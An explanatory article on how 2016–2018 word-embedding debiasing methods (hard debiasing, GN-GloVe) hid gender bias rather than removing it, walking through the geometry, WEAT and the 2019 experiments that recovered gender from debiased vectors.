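# Debiasing that hides bias instead of removing it, from word embeddings to aligned language models

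## Word vectors, the gender direction and the first debiasing methods (2016–2018)

In research on language technology, debiasing means altering a system so that it stops reproducing a social bias learned from its training text, such as the association of nursing with women and engineering with men. The first methods to draw wide attention appeared between 2016 and 2018 and altered word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs then used to represent words. They worked very well by the usual measure of the time, but that measure did not show whether they had removed the bias or only hidden it. Bias is hidden if one measure of it falls while other measures still detect it, and removed if no relevant measure detects it and no later use brings it back. The distinction still matters because developers now train large language models on demonstrations and preferences (alignment tuning), partly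 to stop them from producing stereotypes, and a model that no longer produces a stereotype may still encode it.

### How a program learns a word vector

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, usually around 300, that places a word at a point in a space with that many dimensions. The information lies in the words' relative positions, since words with related meanings end up near one another. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. The embeddings of this period were "static", meaning that each word had one vector regardless of the sentence, so "nursing" had the same vector in "nursing a patient" and "nursing a baby".

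The vectors come from text alone. The program word2vec made them cheap: Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reported learning good ones from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. In its skip-gram version, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, refined, the program moves through a text and tries to predict the neighbours of each word. Every word has two vectors, $v$ for when it stands in the centre and $v'$ for when it is a neighbour. The model's probability that word $O$ occurs near word $I$ is

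$$p(O\mid I)=\frac{\exp(v'_O\cdot v_I)}{\sum_{w}\exp(v'_w\cdot v_I)}$$

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training nudges the vectors so that the neighbours actually found in the text become more probable.

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which can be millions of words, so Mikolov and colleagues replaced it with a shortcut called negative sampling. For each true neighbour, the program draws a few random words (two to five suffice for a large corpus) and adjusts the vectors to distinguish the true neighbour from the random ones. This pushes words that occur in similar contexts towards similar positions. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) derives this effect from the training rule. If "nurse" and "receptionist" occur in similar sentences, their vectors move closer together,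 whether the similarity comes from the work or from the surrounding pronouns.

GloVe, the other standard method, starts by counting. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, tabulated how often each word $j$ occurs near each word $i$ and called the count $X_{ij}$. Their motivating example compares "ice" with "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable, while for "water" and "fashion" the ratio was close to one. The ratio picks out what distinguishes the two words and cancels the rest. GloVe fits vectors $w$, context vectors $\tilde w$ and offsets $b$, $\tilde b$ by minimising

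$$J=\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

with a weight $f$ that keeps rare pairs from counting too much and stops growing once a pair has occurred 100 times.

The formula explains why a gender direction should exist. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so a good fit makes $(w_{ice}-w_{steam})\cdot\tilde w_k$ approximate the logarithm of the ratio for context word $k$. If "he" and "she" replace "ice" and "steam", the difference between their vectors reflects which words occur more often near "he" than near "she". Grammar and biology account for part of this pattern and stereotypes for another part, but the counts do not separate the two.

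### Angles, projections and probes

Some geometry is unavoidable from here on. The length of a vector $u$ is $\|u\|=\sqrt{u\cdot u}$. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. For vectors of length 1, dot product and cosine are the same number.

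Given a direction $g$ of length 1, the component of $w$ along $g$ is $w\cdot g$, which papers often call the projection of $w$ on $g$. Debiasing subtracts this component, leaving $w-(w\cdot g)\,g$, which is at right angles to $g$. For example, if $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $g=(1,\,0)$, the component is 0.6 and subtracting it leaves $(0,\,0.8)$. In 300 dimensions, the same step sets the component along $g$ to zero without changing $w$ in the 299 dimensions perpendicular to it.

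Researchers test for a property in a representation (any vector inside a model that stands for a word, a text or a state of processing) by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the vector. The property is recoverable if some probe predicts it better than chance. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a network to predict people's occupations from short biographies, froze it, and then trained a probe to predict each person's gender from the network's last internal vector. With ordinary GloVe vectors as input, the probe was right 86% of the time, although nobody had trained the network to represent gender.

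Their probe was a linear classifier. It computes one weighted sum, $a\cdot x+b$, and assigns a class based on whether the sum is positive, so its boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) are both linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier can have a curved boundary. An SVM with an RBF kernel compares a new vector with stored training examples and gives closer ones more weight, using the factor $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2)$. A small neural network computes several weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each (such as setting negative values to zero) and combines the results.

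A kernel SVM can separate some classes that a linear probe cannot. Suppose $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ belong to one class and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ to the other. No straight line separates the classes, and both have the same average, the origin, but a kernel SVM separates them easily. A linear probe can still use any direction in the space, so it may separate vectors that have nothing left along $he-she$.

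### How researchers found and measured the bias

Word vectors became famous for arithmetic such as "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France", which Mikolov and colleagues showed lands closer to "Paris" than to any other word. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to a word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. The results included the pairing in the paper's title and "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse".

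The title example is a little weaker than it looks, because the usual search discards the input words and so cannot return "woman is to computer programmer", however well it fits. Bolukbasi and colleagues also searched for whole pairs $(x,y)$ whose difference is parallel to $she-he$. They scored each pair by $\cos(she-he,\;x-y)$ and considered only pairs whose words lie fairly close together. Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged each of the top 150 pairs. They rated 72 as appropriate, such as "queen–king", and 29 as stereotyped, including "sewing–carpentry" and "nurse–surgeon".

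A measure for single words follows from the same geometry. In the notation of Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, the bias of a word is

$$\text{bias}(w)=w\cdot(he-she)$$

so that positive values lean male and negative values female. On the Google News vectors, the most female occupations were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, the most male maestro, skipper and protege. Occupations' positions on this line correlated at 0.51 with the crowd's ratings of how stereotyped they were, and at 0.81 with their positions in a GloVe embedding built from web pages, so the pattern was no quirk of one corpus or algorithm. Simple counting would have missed some of it: "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what they find unusual.

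For a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged over a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

Here $g$ is the gender direction and $c$ sets the strictness. With $c=1$, the measured bias across 327 occupations was 0.08, which is not large, since two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. The persuasive evidence is which words fall on the male side and which on the female side.

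A second team came at the problem from psychology. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) times people as they sort words into categories, and takes faster sorting as a sign that two concepts are linked in the mind. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It takes two equal sets of target words $X$ and $Y$, say mathematics words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, say male and female terms. The association of one word is

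$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size is the gap between the two target sets in units of standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The largest possible value is 2.

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The test pools the target words, repeatedly splits them at random into two equal halves, and measures how often a random split gives a bigger difference than the real one. Two sets of eight words can be split in 12,870 ways, few enough to try them all. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues instead sampled 100,000 splits and fitted a normal curve to the results. That paper favors the exact count because its own data were not always normal.

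| Targets | Attributes | $d$, people (IAT) | $d$, GloVe (WEAT) | $p$, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | $10^{-7}$ |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | $10^{-3}$ |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | $10^{-2}$ |

The two columns of effect sizes can't be compared directly, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. WEAT also systematically overestimates bias, as Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites this result as a reason to interpret WEAT scores with caution.

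WEAT is also closely related to the projection measure. For vectors of length 1, $s(w,A,B)$ equals $w\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$, where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of the two attribute lists. If those lists are "he, man, son" and "she, woman, daughter", the test measures the position of $w$ along another estimate of the gender direction. The career and family test is a more independent check because it uses first names instead of such terms.

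Not all of the associations are prejudice. Using a variant of the test, Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in US labour statistics for 2015. In the preprint of the same work, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued that prejudice differs from other regularities in language only in its consequences, so no algorithm alone could eliminate it and a system would have to compensate for it instead. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that the associations might sometimes be useful statistics but still recommended erring towards neutrality. Their example was a search engine ranking two students' web pages that differ only in the names John and Mary. With the original vectors, a search for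 a computer science student would rank John's page higher.

### Hard debiasing, step by step

The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which later papers call hard debiasing, edits a finished embedding in three steps. It first scales every vector to length 1.

The opening step finds the gender direction. A single pair such as "man" and "woman" is noisy, because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. So the method takes ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. For each pair $D_i$ with midpoint $\mu_i$, it measures how the two words deviate from the midpoint and adds up the results in a matrix:

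$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{w\in D_i}(w-\mu_i)(w-\mu_i)^{\top}$$

In a pair with difference $d_i$, the two words are at $\pm d_i/2$ from the midpoint, so $C$ reduces to $\tfrac14\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}$. Its top principal component is the unit vector $g$ that maximizes $\sum_i (g\cdot d_i)^2$, which gives the line that best fits all ten differences. In the Google News vectors, this component explained most of the variance, far more than the top component of ten random vectors does. This is good evidence that the ten pairs share one dominant direction, but it doesn't show that everything about gender lies on it.

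Next comes neutralising. Every word that is not gendered by definition loses its component along $g$ and returns to length 1:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Someone has to decide which words are gender-specific and therefore exempt from debiasing. Bolukbasi et al. used dictionary definitions to list 218 such words, from "he" to "ballerina", and trained a linear SVM on the list to label the rest of the three-million-word vocabulary. This expanded the exempt list to 6,449 words, but the SVM's F-score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) was only 0.63.

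Finally the method equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". These words keep their gender, but they may differ in other ways too: "babysit" lay much closer to "grandmother". For a pair with midpoint $\mu$, let $\nu=\mu-(\mu\cdot g)\,g$ be the midpoint without its gender component. The two words become

$$\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu-\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

The vectors of an equalised pair now differ only in their components along $g$, which are equal in size and opposite in sign. A neutralised word $w$ has $w\cdot g=0$, so its dot product with either vector is $w\cdot\nu$, where $\nu$ is the part the two vectors share. "Babysit" is therefore equally close to "grandfather" and "grandmother", and the same holds for every neutral word and every equalised pair.

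The paper also describes a soft version, which uses a linear map $T$ chosen to shrink the gender components of neutral words while changing the dot products between words as little as possible. This version removed less of the bias.

Hard debiasing did well on the tests in its original paper. The share of the top 150 she–he pairs that a majority of crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. For "he is to doctor as she is to X", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician", while the appropriate pair "ovarian cancer–prostate cancer" was preserved. The embedding remained about as useful, with scores on two word-similarity benchmarks going from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy benchmark staying at 57.0.

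The drop from 19% to 6% is limited evidence that the method removed bias. Although the crowd judged the pairs independently, the pairs were selected using the same gender direction $g$ that the method had just removed from the neutralised words. Once "she" and "he" are equalised, the difference between their vectors points exactly along $g$. Any two neutralised words differ at right angles to $g$, so their analogy score is zero. A pair like "nurse–surgeon" can therefore no longer appear among the top pairs, whatever else the two vectors contain. The published list is consistent with this, since all nine pairs that a majority still judged stereotypical, such as "hostess–bartender" and "ballerina–dancer", include at least one word from the exempt list of 218.

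### GN-GloVe: gender in a coordinate of its own

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) criticized this procedure on two grounds in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. If the classifier mislabels a word, the error carries over into the debiased vectors. The procedure also removes gender information that some fields, such as medicine, need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains vectors from scratch and tries to confine gender information to reserved dimensions.

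Each vector has two parts, $w=[w^{(a)};\,w^{(g)}]$. The second part is a single coordinate meant to hold gender, and a user who wants neutral vectors can drop it. Training minimises

$$J=J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

where $J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe loss and both weights are 0.8. The term $J_D$ drives words that are male by definition, $\Omega_M$, and female by definition, $\Omega_F$, apart in the reserved coordinate:

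$$J_D=-\,\Big|\sum_{m\in\Omega_M}m^{(g)}-\sum_{f\in\Omega_F}f^{(g)}\Big|$$

Left alone this would push the values towards infinity, so the authors confined every coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. The term $J_E$ acts on the neutral words $\Omega_N$ and penalises any component of their main part along a gender direction $v_g$:

$$J_E=\sum_{w\in\Omega_N}\left(v_g\cdot w^{(a)}\right)^2$$

The direction $v_g$ is the average difference between the vectors of male and female words in a list of pairs, and the program recomputes it at the start of each pass through the data. The penalty is the squared projection onto $v_g$, so it discourages during training the same component that hard debiasing removes exactly afterwards. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) observes that the method cannot repair existing vectors because it requires retraining.

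Zhao and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia and compared three embeddings: plain GloVe, GloVe after hard debiasing, and GN-GloVe.

| Measure | GloVe | Hard-debiased GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection of occupations on he–she | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| Chooses the definitional pair as the match for he–she | 80.2% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Chooses the stereotyped pair | 10.9% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
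| Coreference gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences | 30.2 | 15.7 | 20.5 |

The middle rows come from a multiple-choice test in which the correct match for he–she is a pair like "waiter–waitress" and the stereotyped wrong answer is a pair like "doctor–nurse". GN-GloVe scores very well, but 20 of the 22 definitional pairs were seeds in its training. On the 40 questions built from the other two pairs, it chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 57.5% for plain GloVe and 25% for the hard-debiased vectors.

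The last row is the only one that concerns a working application, coreference resolution, which means deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" is the CEO, and a fair system should do equally well when the sentence has "she". With plain GloVe, the system's F1 score was 76.2 on sentences that fit the stereotype and 46.0 on those that went against it, a gap of 30.2 points. GN-GloVe cut the gap by about a third, and dropping the gender coordinate brought it down to 16.1, roughly level with hard debiasing but still large. The system had also learned from its own training text, so the test doesn't show how much of the remaining gap came from the vectors and how much from that text.

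### What counted as "no bias", and what fell outside it

Both methods relied on a definition of success that neither paper presented as needing defense. For hard debiasing, as Gonen and Goldberg reconstruct it, an embedding is free of gender bias when every word that is not explicitly gendered is equally far from both members of every explicitly gendered pair. GN-GloVe narrows the requirement to a word's projection on the gender direction. Both definitions treat bias as a relation between a neutral word and a gendered one, so they do not cover relations between neutral words, such as "nurse" and "receptionist" or "captain" and "architect".

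Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about this gap. In the extended version of their paper, they call it indirect bias and illustrate it with two sports. When they ranked occupations from "softball" to "football", the words at the softball end were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Apart from "waitress", none of these words is gendered by definition, and neither is "softball". Receptionists do not play more softball than other people. The two words are probably linked because both tend to appear alongside female words in news articles. As a thought experiment, the researchers imagine deleting every explicitly gendered word from the embedding, including "he" and "she". "Receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football".

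They proposed a way to measure how much of a similarity comes from gender. Write $w_\perp$ for a word's vector after subtracting its component along $g$. Then

$$\beta(w,v)=\left(w\cdot v-\frac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}\right)\Big/\,(w\cdot v)$$

is the share of the similarity that disappears along with the gender direction. If two words have a similarity of 0.30, and 0.10 after the subtraction, $\beta$ is 67%. That was the figure for "receptionist" and "softball". For "waitress" it was 35%, and for "bookkeeper" 20%.

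After hard debiasing, the words at the softball end of the axis were "pitcher," "infielder," "major leaguer," "bookkeeper" and "investigator." This was only one axis, and "bookkeeper" was still on the list. The paper called the result a promising qualitative improvement but acknowledged that it could not be quantified, because there was no ground truth for indirect bias.

$\beta$ could not have supplied the number either. Once two words have no component along $g$, subtracting that component changes nothing, so $\beta$ is zero for every pair of neutralised words. It would be zero even if all the stereotypically female occupations still clustered together in the other 299 dimensions. Gonen and Goldberg remark that the extended paper treats indirect bias "mostly as a nuance" and offers no method against it. Their own experiments recovered gender from the vectors of both methods.

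## The 2019 experiments that recovered gender from debiased vectors

In June 2019, Gonen and Goldberg published a paper that tested both methods on the relations that the methods' definitions of bias left out. They used the vectors that the two teams had released, so a faulty reimplementation could not explain their results. They compared the hard-debiased vectors with the original Google News vectors, and GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

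Before debiasing, every word had a bias score, its projection on $he-she$. If a method had removed gender from the neutral words, it should be impossible to tell from the new vectors which words had scored as male and which as female. So Gonen and Goldberg used the old scores as labels and tried to recover them from the new vectors. They started with the 50,000 most frequent words and dropped any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation or were longer than 20 characters. They also dropped the words that each team had listed as gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", since neither method was supposed to neutralise those. That left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

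### Clustering and classification

The first experiment used k-means to split the 500 most male and the 500 most female words, ranked by the old score, into two groups. K-means assigns each point to the nearer of two group averages, recomputes the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. It gets no gender labels. The groups matched the old scores for 99.9% of the words with the original Google News vectors and 100% with the original GloVe vectors, where a random split would match about half. The match was still 92.5% after hard debiasing and 85.6% with GN-GloVe.

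K-means finds gender only if it is among the largest differences between the words, but a classifier trained on labelled examples can detect subtler differences. Gonen and Goldberg therefore took the 5,000 most biased words, half male-biased and half female-biased, trained an SVM with an RBF kernel on a random 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. Its accuracy fell from 98.25% to 88.88% with hard debiasing (from 70 errors to about 445) and from 98.65% to 96.53% with GN-GloVe (from 54 errors to about 139).

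The two tests rank the methods in opposite order. K-means separated the gender groups less accurately with GN-GloVe than with the other method, but the classifier could still recover gender from GN-GloVe's vectors almost as well as before debiasing. A fall in clustering accuracy is therefore weak evidence that gender information has been removed. The paper reports no results for a linear classifier, so its figures don't show how much of the remaining gender information a linear boundary could recover.

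### The company a word keeps

After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg turned this into a second measure of bias, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that originally scored as male:

$$\text{bias}_N(w)=\frac{\#\{\text{neighbours of } w \text{ that originally scored as male}\}}{k}$$

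Here $k$ is the number of neighbours counted, which Kenna (2021) gives as 100 in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*. The neighbours come from the embedding being tested, but their labels always come from the original embedding. The correlation between this measure and a word's original score barely changed after debiasing. It would have disappeared if debiasing had scattered the original groups. The researchers then repeated the comparison for the list of professions that both debiasing teams had used.

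| Test | Google News | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, 1,000 most biased words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| SVM, tested on 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of old score with neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The table suggests that hard debiasing had some effect. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, and for professions hard debiasing reduced that share from 56% to 37%. For GN-GloVe it fell only from 67% to 63%.

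### First names instead of pronouns

In the last experiment, Gonen and Goldberg reran the three gender tests from WEAT. The original mathematics and science tests used terms such as "girl" and "brother", which the debiasing methods handle well. Gonen and Goldberg replaced these terms with eight female and eight male first names, including Amy, Joan, John and Paul.

| WEAT with first names | $p$, hard-debiased | $p$, GN-GloVe |
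|---|---|---|
| Career / family | 0 | $7.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| Mathematics / arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Science / arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

All six associations remain significant at the 5% level, though one only barely. For hard debiasing, the geometry is more informative than the p-values. "Wedding" and "salary" are neutral words, so they have no component along the gender direction, and their dot product with "Amy" or "John" can only come from the other 299 dimensions, whether or not the method also neutralised the names.

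Still, this is the weakest of the experiments. The paper gives no p-values from before debiasing, and p-values do not measure the size of an effect. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) traces a flaw in WEAT to word frequency. Frequent words have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length, so a word with equal dot products with two attribute words will have unequal cosines if one of them is more common. The result also depends heavily on the choice of attribute words. In their tests, "door" came out more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman", both times with the maximum effect size of 2.

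*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) reports effect sizes before and after debiasing for a different set of vectors. These were word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and on a large newswire corpus, then debiased with the paper's own version of hard debiasing. In the career and family test, which uses first names, the effect size on Wikipedia fell from 1.88 to 1.81. On the newswire corpus, a variant that removed two gender directions instead of one lowered it from 1.74 to 1.15, so the outcome depends a good deal on the text.

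### Why the groups survive projection

Gonen and Goldberg explain all of these results by one fact: debiasing changes a word's relation to "he" and "she" but leaves most pairs of other words about as similar as they were. Three invented vectors of length 1 are enough to show it. Let the first coordinate be gender, with "she" at $(1,0,0)$ and "he" at $(-1,0,0)$:

$$\text{nurse}=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)\qquad \text{receptionist}=(0.6,\,0.64,\,0.48)\qquad \text{captain}=(-0.6,\,-0.64,\,0.48)$$

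"Nurse" has a cosine of 0.6 with "she" and −0.6 with "he", a blatant bias. Its cosine with "receptionist" is $0.36+0.512=0.872$, and with "captain" it is −0.872. Hard debiasing sets the first coordinate to zero and rescales what is left to length 1:

$$\text{nurse}=(0,\,1,\,0)\qquad \text{receptionist}=(0,\,0.8,\,0.6)\qquad \text{captain}=(0,\,-0.8,\,0.6)$$

Now all three words are equally far from "he" and "she", and the measured bias is exactly zero. But the cosine of "nurse" with "receptionist" is still 0.80, and with "captain" it is −0.80. Clustering these words still gives the same two groups, because the second coordinate also separated them. That coordinate could represent indoor work, caring, or some mixture without a name, as long as it was correlated with gender across the vocabulary.

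The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. If two words have similarity $s$ and components $a$ and $b$ along the gender direction, their similarity after projection and rescaling is

$$s'=\frac{s-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

The correction $ab$ is a product of two numbers that are usually small. If two occupations on the same side each had the average component of 0.08 and their similarity was 0.500, the correction would lower it to 0.497. The components of 0.6 in the example are far larger than is typical, and even they lowered the similarity only from 0.872 to 0.80.

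Measurements on a real embedding are consistent with this. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* took the 100 nearest neighbours of each of about 275,000 words in a GloVe embedding and computed how much of each similarity disappears when the gender direction is removed. On a weighted average, 11.5% of the neighbours lost more than 3% of their similarity, and only 1.5% lost more than 7%. Hard debiasing reduced the first figure to 6.9%, so it did push out some neighbours that were there because of gender. In the invented example, though, this measure would attribute only 8% of the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" to the gender direction, and it would not count the second coordinate, which keeps them together.

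### A way to measure gender that does not determine it

Gonen and Goldberg's central claim, based on these results, is that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine that association. A word's position on the line from "he" to "she" is a good indicator of how gendered its contexts are. But those contexts shaped the whole vector, and setting one component to zero afterwards does not remove their influence from the rest.

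In a study with a different purpose, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared how gendered a word is in the training text (from counts of how often it occurs with "he", "she" and similar words) with how gendered its vector is. For "nurse" the figure was −0.190 in Wikipedia's text and −1.047 in the word2vec embedding, where negative means female. Across 68 stereotyped words, the average size of the association rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. Across 200 randomly chosen neutral words it barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. They attribute the increase to shared contexts, which draw vectors together even when the words seldom occur side by side. If so, "nurse" is near "she" partly because it is near other words with female associations, and deleting its projection onto the gender direction leaves it near those words.

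This matters because few applications compare a word with "he" or "she". Gonen and Goldberg call such comparisons, and the stereotyped analogies, "party tricks". Their example of a real danger is a program that screens CVs without any information on applicants' gender. If it is trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men, it can still learn to prefer words that are common in men's CVs, and then extend the preference to similar words.

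For example, suppose a linear classifier is trained on the debiased toy vectors, and the past decisions favoured people who had been captains over people who had been nurses. The classifier could use the "captain" vector minus the "nurse" vector as its weights, $(0,-1.8,\,0.6)$, and accept any word with a positive score. "Captain" then scores 1.8 and "nurse" −1.8. "Receptionist", which appeared in none of the training examples, scores −1.08, so the classifier rejects it even though the gender coordinate is zero in all three vectors.

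Gonen and Goldberg's experiments show that a CV classifier would have gender cues available to it. They did not train one, and whether such programs use the cues to anyone's harm is a separate empirical question. In a 2022 lecture, *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Gonen added that bias is harder to measure once the gender direction is gone.

### Are the recovered labels really gender bias?

The labels are somewhat questionable because they are the words' projections on $he-she$ before debiasing, which the paper itself calls an incomplete measure of bias. The experiments show that one can reconstruct this old score from the new vectors, but they do not directly show that the vectors contain stereotypes as people understand them.

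However, the old scores do agree with human judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words with stereotypical gender associations, such as "sewing" and "football", and kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender. Whether a word's vector lay closer to "she" or to "he" matched the crowd's answer 89% of the time. The clustering result also doesn't depend much on that particular pair. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took their labels from a different list of 23 word pairs, mostly family terms, and again found that biased words stayed clustered after projection. Any two reasonable lists of gender pairs will produce similar directions, so this is more a check on the choice of words than a fully independent test. It also seems fair to judge the debiasing methods by this score, because their creators set out to eliminate it.

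The results of the clustering test also depend on the choice of words. Its 1,000 words are less than 4% of the hard-debiasing vocabulary and about 2% of the GN-GloVe vocabulary, and they come from the two ends of the gender-bias scale. Leaving out the middle makes any two groups easier to separate. Some of the most extreme words are also barely neutral. The top of the female list includes "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy", and "mums" is gendered by any definition. A method might do badly on such words but well on the thousands of milder ones.

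The words on the lists quickly become less gendered, though. By the bottom of each 500, the female words include "watchdogs" and "watercolors", and the male ones "grinning" and "impersonation". The SVM test goes further down the ranking, to 5,000 words, about a fifth of the hard-debiasing vocabulary. The professions answer the objection better because nobody picked them for being extreme, and their original bias scores still correlate with the gender bias of their neighbours at 0.606 after hard debiasing. But hard debiasing changed this correlation more than any other in the table, so the objection is partly right, and 92.5% overstates how much bias survives for an ordinary word.

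The hardest problem is that some of what the tests recover may be ordinary meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male and are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) objected that the groups recovered in the experiments might reflect, for instance, types of occupation that happen to coincide with gender stereotypes. The extreme words make this plausible. "Rookie", "training camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee surgery" are all on the male list and could all come from sports pages, while "petite", "bra", "diets" and "sew" suggest fashion and lifestyle sections. K-means may partly be separating newspaper sections. The random split in the SVM test can also make classification easier, since it may put a word in the training set and its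 plural in the test set.

A useful control would be to delete a direction without social meaning and see how well the same tests recover the old positions along it. Gonen and Goldberg did not run this control, but Kenna came close by accident when repeating the tests on a word2vec embedding of a single book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words. The 200 most biased words on each side formed clusters that matched the labels for 99.4% of words before projection and 88.9% after it, much like the Google News figures. In one short novel, the words that occur near "he" and "she" must depend heavily on what a few characters do. If such labels are as easy to recover as labels from billions of words of news, then recovery may be high after projection for many directions, whether or not they carry a stereotype.

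The best evidence that gender does contribute to the clusters comes from changing the text instead of the vectors. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took a random half of the documents and swapped both gendered words, such as "man" and "woman", and first names. For the names, they paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones by frequency and by how strongly each name belongs to one gender. They then trained new vectors. The swaps even out the gender of the people mentioned around a word without changing its topic, so the clusters should have survived if they came only from topics.

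Swapping both gendered words and names in the training text weakened the gender clusters. V-measure, which scores how well the clusters match the gender labels (at most 1), fell by 58% to 0.420 for the newswire vectors and by 39% to 0.609 for the Wikipedia vectors. Retraining alone can't explain the change, because swapping the gendered words without the names also involved retraining and had no comparable effect. Projection reduced the score by only 11% on newswire and 1% on Wikipedia, even with two directions removed and all the paired names equalised.

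So a substantial part of the clustering did come from gender in the text. But a good part remained after the swap, when an SVM still recovered the labels of the Wikipedia vectors with 88.9% accuracy. Some of that may be gender that the word lists missed, and some is probably topic. Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn against trying to reduce this accuracy to chance. "Engineer" and "car" both have male associations, but the link between them may have little to do with gender, and a good embedding should keep it.

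The experiments refute the claim at issue in 2019, that a projection of zero meant gender-neutral vectors, whether or not the recovered signal counts as bias. Schröder and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the experiments are no evidence against measures based on cosine similarity. The experiments do leave open how much of the recovered signal is bias, so 92.5% should not be read as the fraction of bias that remains. But the CV example does not depend on the answer. If past decisions favoured men, a program can use "training camp" as a stand-in for "male" whether the word got its position from stereotypes or from the sports pages.

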